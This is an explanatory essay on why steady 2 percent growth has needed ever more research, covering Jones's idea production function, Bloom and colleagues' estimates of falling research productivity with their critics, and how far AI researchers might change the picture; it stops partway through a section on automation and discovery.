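# Rising research costs and AI: can self-improving AI speed up economic growth, or only keep it at 2 percent?

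## Why does steady growth need ever more research?

Economic growth, as it matters for living standards, is the rise in income per person, meaning the value of what a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that it has run at about 2 percent a year in the United States for 150 years. At that pace, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. This steadiness is odd because the country has many times more researchers than it had a few generations ago, yet growth is no faster. Jones explains this by supposing that each further improvement takes more research than the last. The same theory bears on artificial intelligence because machines able to do research could supply effort that a slowly growing population cannot.

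### Technology as a stock of ideas

Some of the rise in income comes from more machines per worker and some from better schooling. Much of the rest comes from technology, which economists gauge by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what the extra labour and capital would have produced anyway, and treat the remainder as TFP growth. Robert Solow made this calculation in the 1950s for the United States between 1909 and 1949. According to Crawford's essay *Draft for comment*, output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose only about 30 percent, so Solow credited 87.5 percent of the gain to technical factors. The remainder also includes changes that have little to do with technology. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to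 find?*, notes that consumers' shift towards services and workers' declining willingness to move house have both slowed American TFP growth since 2000.

More machines cannot keep income rising for ever, because each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before. Ideas are different, and Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, traced the difference to nonrivalry, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of minerals, salts and a little sugar in water that saves children with severe diarrhoea. The same recipe can be used for any number of children, whereas an hour that a doctor spends on one patient is not available to another.

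Romer illustrates this with a disk drive. A firm that builds a second identical factory doubles its output of storage without designing the drive again. If it also doubles the engineering hours spent on the design, and so gets a drive that holds 30 megabytes instead of 20, its output triples, so doubling every input more than doubles output. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per worker but on the total stock of ideas.

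### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

To turn this into a theory of growth, Romer needed an equation for how fast new ideas arrive. He made the yearly addition to technology proportional to both the skilled labour in research and the existing stock of ideas. He reasoned that an engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago because she can draw on the ideas discovered since.

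If new ideas arrive in proportion to old ones, the percentage growth rate of technology depends only on research effort. A constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged how much depended on this assumption, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were petering out, and in 1990 he saw nothing in recent history to suggest that they were.

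Five years later, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) tested Romer's equation against data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. Romer's equation implies that productivity growth should also have risen about fivefold, but it showed no upward trend. In Japan, the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while productivity growth fell. Jones argued that adding countries together would not change the result, because research effort rose steeply in all four he examined (the United States, Japan, France and Germany). This matters because countries may borrow most of their ideas from abroad, in which case counting only a country's own researchers would be misleading.

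The evidence that growth has been steady is a little weaker than it looks. Jones fitted a trend to American income per person from 1880 to 1929, extended it to 1987, and overestimated income that year by only about 5 percent. But growth varies from year to year, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is wide, running from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. That range allows for a modest increase in growth but not a fivefold one.

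Some economists, including Young in the early paper *Growth Without Scale Effects*, accepted Jones's facts but kept a version of Romer's assumption. In their models, a bigger economy makes more kinds of product and spreads its research across them, so research effort per product stays constant and growth stays steady. Only evidence on individual products can settle whether this is right. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gathered case studies for this purpose in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and the results count against these models.

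### The idea production function

Jones's own remedy, in Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was to keep Romer's framework and loosen the equation. The general version goes by the name of the idea production function, and it links new technology to research effort and to the technology already found:

dA/dt = delta × R^lambda × A^(1 − beta)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. R is research effort, which combines people, equipment and computing, adjusted for quality and price. As Clancy explains, this adjustment is commonly made by dividing total research spending by a scientist's salary, which gives the number of scientists the money could have hired. Delta is a constant that sets the scale.

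Lambda, the duplication parameter, measures how much a simultaneous increase in research effort raises the flow of discoveries once overlap between researchers is taken into account. At a lambda of 1, no effort is lost to overlap, so doubling the effort doubles the flow. At 0.5, doubling the effort raises the flow by only 41 percent. Beta, the diminishing returns parameter, measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. Romer's equation is the special case in which lambda is 1 and beta is 0.

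Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = delta × R^lambda / A^beta

For growth to hold steady, the top and the bottom of that fraction have to grow at the same pace. R^lambda grows lambda times as fast as R, and A^beta grows beta times as fast as A. So steady growth requires

growth rate of R = (beta / lambda) × growth rate of A

For any beta above zero, research effort has to grow forever just to keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Constant effort is enough when beta is zero.

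If lambda is 1, each doubling of technology needs 2^beta times the research effort of the previous doubling. Jones reports a beta of about 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which means each doubling needs about 8.6 times the research effort of the last. Jones also reports a beta of about 0.2 for the number of transistors on a computer chip, which means each doubling needs about 15 percent more effort. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, roughly the American record of the past half-century, a beta of 3.1 means that research effort must grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years.

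Bloom and colleagues express the same relation by writing the growth rate as research effort times research productivity, which is the percentage rate of progress per unit of effort. When effort rises 8.6-fold and growth stays the same, research productivity has fallen to less than an eighth of its earlier level.

We can estimate only the ratio of beta to lambda from a history of steady growth. For example, a beta of 1.55 with a lambda of 0.5 fits the same record as a beta of 3.1 with a lambda of 1. The inverse of this ratio, lambda divided by beta, is usually called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, after accounting for duplicated work. The value of r is about 0.32 for the whole economy and 5 for chips.

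### Level effects and growth effects

A country can expand its research faster than its population for a long time by moving more of its people into research, but not forever, because the share of people who do research has a limit. As long as people do the research, research effort in the long run grows only as fast as the population, and technology grows at lambda / beta times that rate. In this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth. If the population grew by 1 percent a year and beta were 3.1, technology would grow by about 0.3 percent a year.

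In such a world a one-off increase in research has a level effect: income ends up permanently higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect would be a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, which is what Romer's equation implied. Suppose that technology is growing by 1 percent a year with beta at 3.1 and lambda at 1. Research effort jumps tenfold overnight and then resumes its former growth of 3.1 percent a year. The idea production function gives this path:

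| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology, as a multiple of its level without the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.1 |

Multiplying research by ten and keeping it at that level forever yields a little over twice the technology, because 10 raised to the power 1/3.1 is about 2.1.

Level effects can still matter, and with a low beta they can last for centuries. Jones calculates that with a beta of 3, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent. With a beta of 0.2, it takes 203 years.

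Much of the 2 percent growth comes from level effects, which must run out at some point. In what Jones calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation for the United States since 1950, population growth, the only source that need not run out, contributed just 0.3 of the 2 percentage points. The growing share of people in research contributed 0.7, rising education 0.5, a better allocation of talent and resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. The split between population growth and research share depends on a parameter that Jones assumed.

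### Two meanings of an exponentially rising cost

The statement that progress has an exponentially rising cost is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters a good deal for forecasts.

The need for ever more research may mean that a constant percentage gain each year requires research effort that grows exponentially. The idea production function describes this case. Research effort and technology both grow exponentially, and at a beta of 3.1 effort grows faster.

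It may instead mean that each equal absolute step takes a multiple of the research needed for the last, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. Say technology stands at 10, and each further unit takes twice as much research as the one before. The research needed per unit then rises 1,024-fold on the way from 10 to 20, and another millionfold on the way from 20 to 40. To keep technology growing at 1 percent a year, research effort would have to grow by about 12 percent a year through the first doubling and about 23 percent a year through the second. The required rate would keep rising with further doublings, so steady growth would soon become impossible in practice. In the idea production function, beta would rise with every advance. If beta stayed at 3.1, the research needed per unit would rise only about 4.3-fold with each doubling of technology, which would make steady growth demanding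 rather than impossible.

The two patterns are easy to confuse because the choice of unit can make the first look like the second. Measured in transistors per chip, progress follows the idea production function with a low beta. But each doubling of the transistor count costs 15 percent more than the last, so progress measured in doublings looks logarithmic. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper.

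Some economists dispute that definition, and Clancy illustrates the disagreement with a simplified history of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly regular 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Annual percentage growth therefore fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. Critics of Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas for better corn got no harder to find, since the same effort kept adding the same number of bushels. This corresponds to a beta of exactly 1 in the idea production function. The critics' point about plant breeding seems fair, but the percentage definition is the right one for studying steady income growth, which means growth by a constant percentage every year.

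### When one input cannot replace another

The symbol R lumps people, equipment and computing into a single quantity, as if more of one could always make up for a lack of another. How far this holds depends on the elasticity of substitution, sigma. Sigma is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. A high sigma means the two replace each other easily.

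A bakery needs bakers and ovens. Extra bakers can get somewhat more bread out of the same ovens by loading them faster and running them through the night, but no number of bakers can make bread without an oven. Sigma is below 1 here, so each input is essential, and economists call the two complements. If sigma is 0.5 and bakers and ovens matter equally at the start, an unlimited supply of bakers would at most double the output of bread. A laboratory with unlimited thinking and a fixed set of instruments would have a similar limit if sigma between thinking and instruments is below 1.

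## How fast have research costs risen, and is the measure sound?

The best-known estimates come from a study by Bloom and colleagues, released as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They found that research productivity, which Romer's theory assumes is constant, fell in nearly every field they examined, often by 3 to 10 percent a year. Critics have since disputed the study's measure of research productivity, its data and its interpretation of the results.

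### Counting research effort

Bloom and colleagues converted research spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The measure covers equipment and materials as well as salaries, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if employers pay them less.

They divided research spending by wages rather than consumer prices because wages rise along with technology. Suppose a country always employs 1,000 researchers, who keep technology growing at 2 percent a year. Their pay also grows at about 2 percent, so after a century, research spending adjusted for consumer prices is about seven times as high. By that measure, research productivity would seem to have collapsed, even though the same number of researchers still produces the same growth.

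Graduate pay is an imperfect measure of what a researcher costs. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional, so the wage series rises too slowly and research effort appears to rise too fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the calculations in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, first with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year, then with income per person in place of the wage. Beta for the American economy was 2.5 and 2.6, somewhat below the usual figure of about 3.1, and beta for chips stayed at 0.2. The measure may also understate the rise in research inputs, because dividing by wages treats a dollar spent on computing as a dollar spent on labour, and computing has become far cheaper relative to labour.

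### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment from 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated the share of research devoted to semiconductors from the share of patents that concerned them. Research effort rose 18-fold while the pace of doubling held steady, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year.

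The size of the rise depends on whose spending one includes. The strictest count for the industry gives an eightfold rise, and the broadest gives a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall in research productivity, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since in 1971 it was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

In the idea production function, research productivity falls beta times as fast as technology grows, so these numbers give a beta of 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. The strictest count gives 0.14 and the broadest 0.22, and even the Intel figure gives only 0.4. Beta for chips is therefore low whichever companies one counts.

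Research productivity in chips fell so fast, despite the field's mild diminishing returns, because research effort grew so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chips attracted this effort because they are a general purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, so better chips were worth their rising research cost.

### Crops, medicine and firms

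American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues measured the research behind them using a narrow count of breeding and genetic modification, and a broad count that adds crop protection, such as work on herbicides and pesticides. From 1969 to 2009, the narrow count rose 6-fold to 23-fold, depending on the crop, and the broad count rose 1.7-fold to 7-fold. Research productivity fell for every crop on both counts, except for cotton on the broad count, where it rose by 1.3 percent a year.

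The evidence from medicine is rougher because spending on research into a particular disease is hard to isolate. The study instead measures effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials about the disease, and progress by the years of life saved as death rates fall. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity in breast cancer fell by a factor of 8 per publication and 23 per trial. For all cancers together, it fell by a factor of only 1.2 per publication and 4.8 per trial. In both cases it rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas can become easier to find for a while. Publications are an awkward measure of effort because researchers who split the same work into more papers would appear to be working harder.

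Drug approvals avoid that problem. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend after 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then recovered somewhat, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold.

To find out whether these fields were typical, Bloom and colleagues examined listed American companies that report research spending. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and sales growth per unit of effort fell 9-fold. Fewer than 5 percent of the firms had nearly constant research productivity. Effort rose steeply inside individual firms too, which bears on the theory of Young and others that research effort per product stays constant as products multiply. But sales growth is a poor measure of ideas, because many companies grow quickly when young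 and slowly once they have filled their market, regardless of their research.

### The American economy

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. This effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has fallen by a factor of a little under 2. They conclude that research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

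If research productivity had stayed at its 1930s level, the 23-fold rise in research effort would have lifted TFP growth from its long-run average of about 1.5 percent a year to about 35 percent. Any rival explanation has to account for the gap between that figure and actual growth, as well as for the much smaller slowdown of recent decades.

Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent, so beta is a little over 3. The working paper estimates it at 3.4, and Jones uses a later figure of 3.1. If lambda is set at 0.75 instead of 1 to allow for duplicated work, research productivity falls by 4.1 percent a year and beta drops to about 2.6. The returns to research, lambda divided by beta, are still about 0.3.

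These are the working paper's estimates wherever it measures progress in percentages:

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, broad count | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
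| Soybeans, broad count | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broad count | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat, narrow count | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, broad count | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

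The figure for the economy depends heavily on how much early research the records miss. A good deal of invention in the 1930s probably happened in workshops that reported no research budget. If the true effort of that decade was three times the recorded one, research productivity fell about 14-fold instead of 41-fold, and beta is about 2.2 instead of 3.1. A permanent tenfold rise in research effort would then eventually raise technology almost threefold, compared with a little over twofold at a beta of 3.1. That is a sizeable difference for a forecast, but a beta of 2.2 is still far from Romer's beta of zero.

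Bloom and colleagues report in their online appendix that the number of American researchers rose about as much as their measure of research spending. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number of researchers has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.

### Germany and China

The United States might be a special case. It led the world in technology throughout the period and grew unusually fast after the Second World War, so perhaps some decline was to be expected. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same firm-level method to Germany and China in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*

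The German data come from an annual innovation survey that covered almost 65,000 firms between 1992 and 2017, many of them small. Only 230 to 1,317 firms, depending on the measure of progress, had answered often enough for their data to be used. Research effort per firm grew by 1.5 to 4.9 percent a year, while research productivity fell by 2.4 to 7.8 percent a year. The average fall was 5.2 percent, almost the same as in the American economy.

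Boeing and Hünermund studied listed companies in China between 2001 and 2019. Research effort grew by more than 20 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 24 percent a year, which would halve it every three years. These figures are a poor measure of how hard ideas are to find, because the share of the companies that did any research rose from 40 percent to 91 percent between the two decades, as Chinese growth came to depend less on new factories and more on innovation. Within the second decade, research productivity fell by a more ordinary 7.3 percent a year.

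The German result makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to the United States. It can't show whether the method is sound, because the German study also measures ideas by sales growth and so has the same weakness as the original.

### Is a percentage the right yardstick?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, argued that exponential growth should not be treated as normal just because exponential models are easy to write down. By his count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and had become about 32 million times denser. An early draft of the study estimated that research effort had risen 25-fold. DeLong did not find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling.

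In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated how much this choice changes the result. If an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Transistor counts fit both descriptions equally well.

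For chips, then, the direction of the trend depends on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. For the economy, gains have become harder to achieve by either measure, because beta is above 1. Ignoring duplication, the absolute gain from a unit of research effort varies with A^(1 − beta). As technology advances, an absolute gain of a given size therefore takes less research if beta is below 1 and more if beta is above 1, while a given percentage gain takes more in both cases. TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year since the 1930s has raised TFP a little more than threefold, so a year's absolute gain is at most about three times what it was. Research effort has risen 23-fold, so each absolute step in TFP now takes at least seven times as much research as it did in the 1930s.

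The same test applies to crops. Guzey and colleagues note that yields of all four crops rose by a roughly constant number of bushels or pounds a year. Research on corn yields rose at least fivefold in the data of Bloom and colleagues, whereas Clancy's simplified history of corn assumed it was constant. An extra bushel per acre therefore came to require several times as much research. Cotton is again the exception when research is counted broadly.

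Guzey and colleagues have a better case in medicine. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement nearly everywhere else, but for diseases they count years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that fitting the definition to the past trend makes the output of ideas look constant by construction, so any increase in researchers must appear as a fall in productivity. They calculate that research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 1.9 if ideas were measured as percentages, but would have risen 1.2-fold on a logarithmic measure, where each added year of life takes more ideas than the last. The medical results show that keeping up the old pace takes more research, but they don't yield a beta comparable with the others.

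The objection changes little for a forecast of income growth, which is itself a percentage. It matters more when applying the chip figure to AI, because beta depends on the unit. Suppose a chip's useful capability grows only with the square root of its transistor count. Capability then grows by about 17 percent a year instead of 35, beta doubles to 0.4, and the returns to research fall from about 5 to about 2.5. Results in the online appendix are somewhat reassuring. When Bloom and colleagues measure progress by TFP in chip manufacturing instead of transistor counts, they get a beta of 0.3 with either of the alternative wage series. It is a separate question how much a doubling of chips, or of software efficiency, adds to what an AI system can do.

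### Are the cases and data good enough?

According to the blog Nintil, Intel dominates research spending in the later years of the semiconductor data. Some of the other companies, such as Analog Devices, may never have put a chip on the Moore's law chart. On this argument, Intel may simply have become bad at research. Its research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose 2.4-fold, and AMD's chips then improved much faster on a standard speed test. AMD had help from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that had taken over its manufacturing, and could learn from what Intel had already done.

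To avoid this problem, Nintil dropped chip design and counted only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, the companies that shrink transistors. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil treats this as a match for Bloom and colleagues' lowest estimate, but that estimate is an eightfold rise over 43 years, not 20. The recount therefore implies a faster decline in research productivity, of about 10 percent a year, and a beta of about 0.3. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so the true figure is probably lower.

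Nintil accepts the study's result but questions the model's assumption of constant research productivity. It argues that if progress has needed exponentially rising effort in every decade on record, that assumption was never reasonable, and the rising effort doesn't show that something has gone wrong with science. This is a fair objection to reading the study as evidence of decay, but it doesn't change a forecast of how much effort the next doubling will take.

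Guzey and colleagues raise a broader doubt about case studies. An economist studying computing a century ago would have found gears or electromechanical relays getting harder to improve, and could not have foreseen the transistor. Research might become less productive within each field while new fields open fast enough to keep research as a whole as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues respond with the calculation for the whole economy, which counts gains from new and old fields equally. They concede that research that creates new products could still have constant productivity if all the extra research went into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing country would leave such rewarding work to a fixed number of people.

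The case therefore depends mostly on the economy-wide figure, which relies on TFP. Guzey and colleagues call TFP a terrible measure of innovation. It is certainly noisy, and it probably misses some of the benefit of new products. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, true TFP growth would have to be above 30 percent a year today. A smaller error could still matter. If true TFP growth had averaged 2.5 percent instead of 1.5 percent throughout, and research productivity had still fallen 5 percent a year, beta would be 2.

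### Does technology wear out?

Some research only makes up for losses. Insects evolve resistance to pesticides, so plant breeders have to work just to maintain yields, and a warming climate may add to that work. If these losses have grown, net progress could slow even if researchers are as productive as ever.

In agriculture, direct evidence suggests that this is not the main explanation. According to an essay published by the OECD, Clancy's review of the research found that broader measures of American farm technology have also slowed, and found no easy way to blame the slowdown on climate or pests. This cannot be the explanation for the whole economy, because about a third of all technology would have to disappear every year to hide 35 percent growth.

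A smaller rate of loss is plausible, and it would affect the timing of an AI-driven acceleration. Suppose research adds 2 percent a year to technology and 1 percent wears out, leaving net growth of 1 percent. If effort rises tenfold, research adds 20 percent and net growth initially jumps to 19 percent. With no wear, growth would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. With beta at 3.1, technology ends up only a little over twice as high as it would have been without the extra effort, whether or not any of it wears out.

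### Ideas or markets?

The earlier study combines two steps, from research spending to ideas and from ideas to growth. The most important recent test, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), separates them. It tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has been rising. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for declined.

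An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of the work. The average firm's number of patents per research dollar has risen by 50 percent since 1977, although the data vary too much for us to be confident that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. The stock market value of the average patent, however, has fallen.

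The Asterisk essay takes this to mean that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that individual American firms raised their productivity as fast as before, but that less productive firms took market share from more productive ones. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attributed most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders.

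Patents are a more direct measure of invention than sales or TFP, but patenting habits change. Bloom and colleagues mention a 1994 survey of earlier research on falling patents per research dollar. That ratio fell in one period and rose in the next, which may partly reflect what companies choose to patent. The steady relationship between patents and productivity also fits poorly with the essay's conclusion, because one would expect that relationship to weaken if markets were wasting more and more inventions.

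A further difficulty is that the relationship links growth in patents to growth in productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's productivity rises by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent rise in its patents. Steady productivity growth of 1 percent a year then requires patents to grow by 5 percent a year, doubling every 14 years. If each patent still takes the same amount of research, research effort must also grow by 5 percent a year. Steady growth therefore needs exponentially rising research even though patents have not become harder to produce, because each patent raises productivity by a smaller percentage than the last. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas are getting harder to find, since they define an idea as a percentage gain, so the dispute is partly about what counts as an idea.

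*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that the effect of AI researchers depends on what is holding growth back. If Bloom and colleagues are right, it says, adding researchers, human or artificial, is enough to start a new era of rapid growth. If the constraint lies elsewhere, AI researchers may achieve much less. The first claim is too optimistic, because a tenfold rise in research effort yields little when beta is 3.1. The second needs qualifying, because economy-wide estimates of beta compare research spending with TFP and so already include whatever markets wasted in between. A forecast based on these estimates is too pessimistic if governments can repair the markets, and too optimistic if businesses can't absorb a sudden surge of inventions as well as they absorbed those that arrived gradually.

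The distinction matters most inside an AI company. When its researchers find a better training method, they can use it in the next model without first winning customers from a rival. If the losses in the wider economy come mainly from markets, the beta for AI progress could be much lower than 3.1. How much lower can't be estimated from patents across all industries, so it has to be estimated from the record of AI research.

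## Why does each improvement cost more than the last?

Beta measures how fast research costs rise but does not explain why. The reasons matter for a forecast because AI could remove some of them and barely affect others. If AI only adds research effort, beta stays the same and the gain is a level effect. If AI removes something that makes research harder as technology advances, beta falls and all later research goes further. Duplicated work affects lambda rather than beta.

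### Easy discoveries come first

In an essay for VoxEU, an economics website, Bloom and colleagues compare research to drilling for oil. Geologists kept forecasting a peak in production and companies kept finding more oil, but the newer deposits cost more to extract. Ideas can likewise become more expensive to find without running out.

A simple model of search gives the same result even if nobody can tell in advance which ideas are easy. Suppose researchers try ideas at random from an endless pool. After 100 trials, the chance that the next one beats everything so far is 1 in 101, and after 1,000 trials it is 1 in 1,001. Suppose also that the chance of beating technology at level A is proportional to 1/A^3.1, and that each success raises A by the same percentage on average. Each doubling of technology then takes about 8.6 times as many trials as the one before, as in the idea production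 function with a beta of 3.1.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) objects that such explanations can be circular. People infer from falling productivity that the remaining discoveries are hard, then use that difficulty to explain the fall. The phrase "low-hanging fruit" may also understate how difficult the old discoveries were. For drugs, the paper suggests a more specific meaning of the phrase, which is laboratory tests that predict well how patients will respond. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure as examples. These models led to effective drugs, and once those drugs became cheap, there was little money in using the same models to find more. Companies turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory models predict poorly.

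AI can't make easy discoveries available again once they have been made. It can make trials cheaper, or rank candidates so that researchers skip the hopeless ones. Skipping nine trials in ten would have the same effect as a tenfold rise in research effort, which would eventually only about double the level of technology. AI also sometimes opens new areas of research. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists structures they had never had. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Hill and Stein found that basic research on those proteins then grew relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

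### The burden of knowledge

Research may also get harder because people have to learn more before they can add anything, as Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). Every researcher is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited speed. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

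The microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

Benjamin Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, with increases in all 36 fields of technology. The age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though he found ages for only about 56,000 of them, who were not a random sample. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents.

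Teams were also larger in fields where patents built on more earlier patents, as the theory predicts. This comparison is useful evidence because teams could have grown over time for other reasons, such as cheaper communication. Age at first patent hardly differed between fields. Jones argues that this is because people avoid a field that demands extra years of study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly instead of studying longer.

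A rough calculation suggests the size of this effect. The time between an inventor's patents barely changed over the period, but inventors shared each patent with more colleagues, so patents per inventor fell by about a quarter, or 1.2 percent a year. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Benjamin Jones found that the mean age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did the work they are known for rose by six years over the 20th century. Losing six years from a 35-year career reduces its output by about a sixth, which adds a decline of only 0.2 percent a year over a century.

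Together these come to a little over a quarter of the 5 percent yearly fall in American research productivity. If AI removed only that part, beta would drop from 3.1 to about 2.2, and extra research effort would yield more growth. The true share could be higher if specialists also produce less valuable patents, or lower, since Fort and colleagues found patents per unit of research input rising.

AI seems better placed to remove this cause than any of the others. A company trains a model once and can then copy everything it has learned, so the knowledge in a model is almost as easy to transfer as a machine. One model can also cover the fields of many specialists. But even a model trained on everything ever written would lack the knowledge that nobody wrote down. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, notes that the same experiment can give different results in different laboratories because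 of details that seemed unimportant. The OECD essay adds that most published biomedical research may be false or irrelevant. And as long as people have to check an AI's work, they need to learn the field themselves.

### Duplicated work

When more teams work at the same time, more of them pursue the same discovery. If lambda, the exponent on research effort that accounts for this duplication, is 0.75, the 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s was equivalent to only about a 10.5-fold rise without duplication.

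Drug companies, for example, often work on the same targets, the particular molecules in the body that most drugs act on. Shaywitz reports that Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug company insitro, found that about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. Some of this repetition is useful, since most drugs fail and a later one may be safer.

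A thousand copies of one AI model could divide up a problem, record every failed experiment and repeat an experiment only to check its result. If that raised lambda from 0.75 to 1 with beta at 2.6, the eventual gain from a tenfold increase in research effort would rise from 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold. Such coordination works best inside one organisation. Rival companies would still race for the same patents, and copies of one model may favour the same ideas.

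There is some evidence that AI crowds scientists into fewer topics. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may simply have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference is a poor estimate of AI's effect on their output. The narrowing is small, and AlphaFold2 seems to have widened the range of topics.

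### Can too much automation slow discovery?

Bazzichi and colleagues built a model of how AI might change what researchers choose to work on. In the model, firms make discoveries by combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often than combinations of neighbouring ones, but add more to knowledge when they work. AI and people divide the research tasks. As AI's share grows, every combination becomes more likely to succeed, and distant combinations benefit most.

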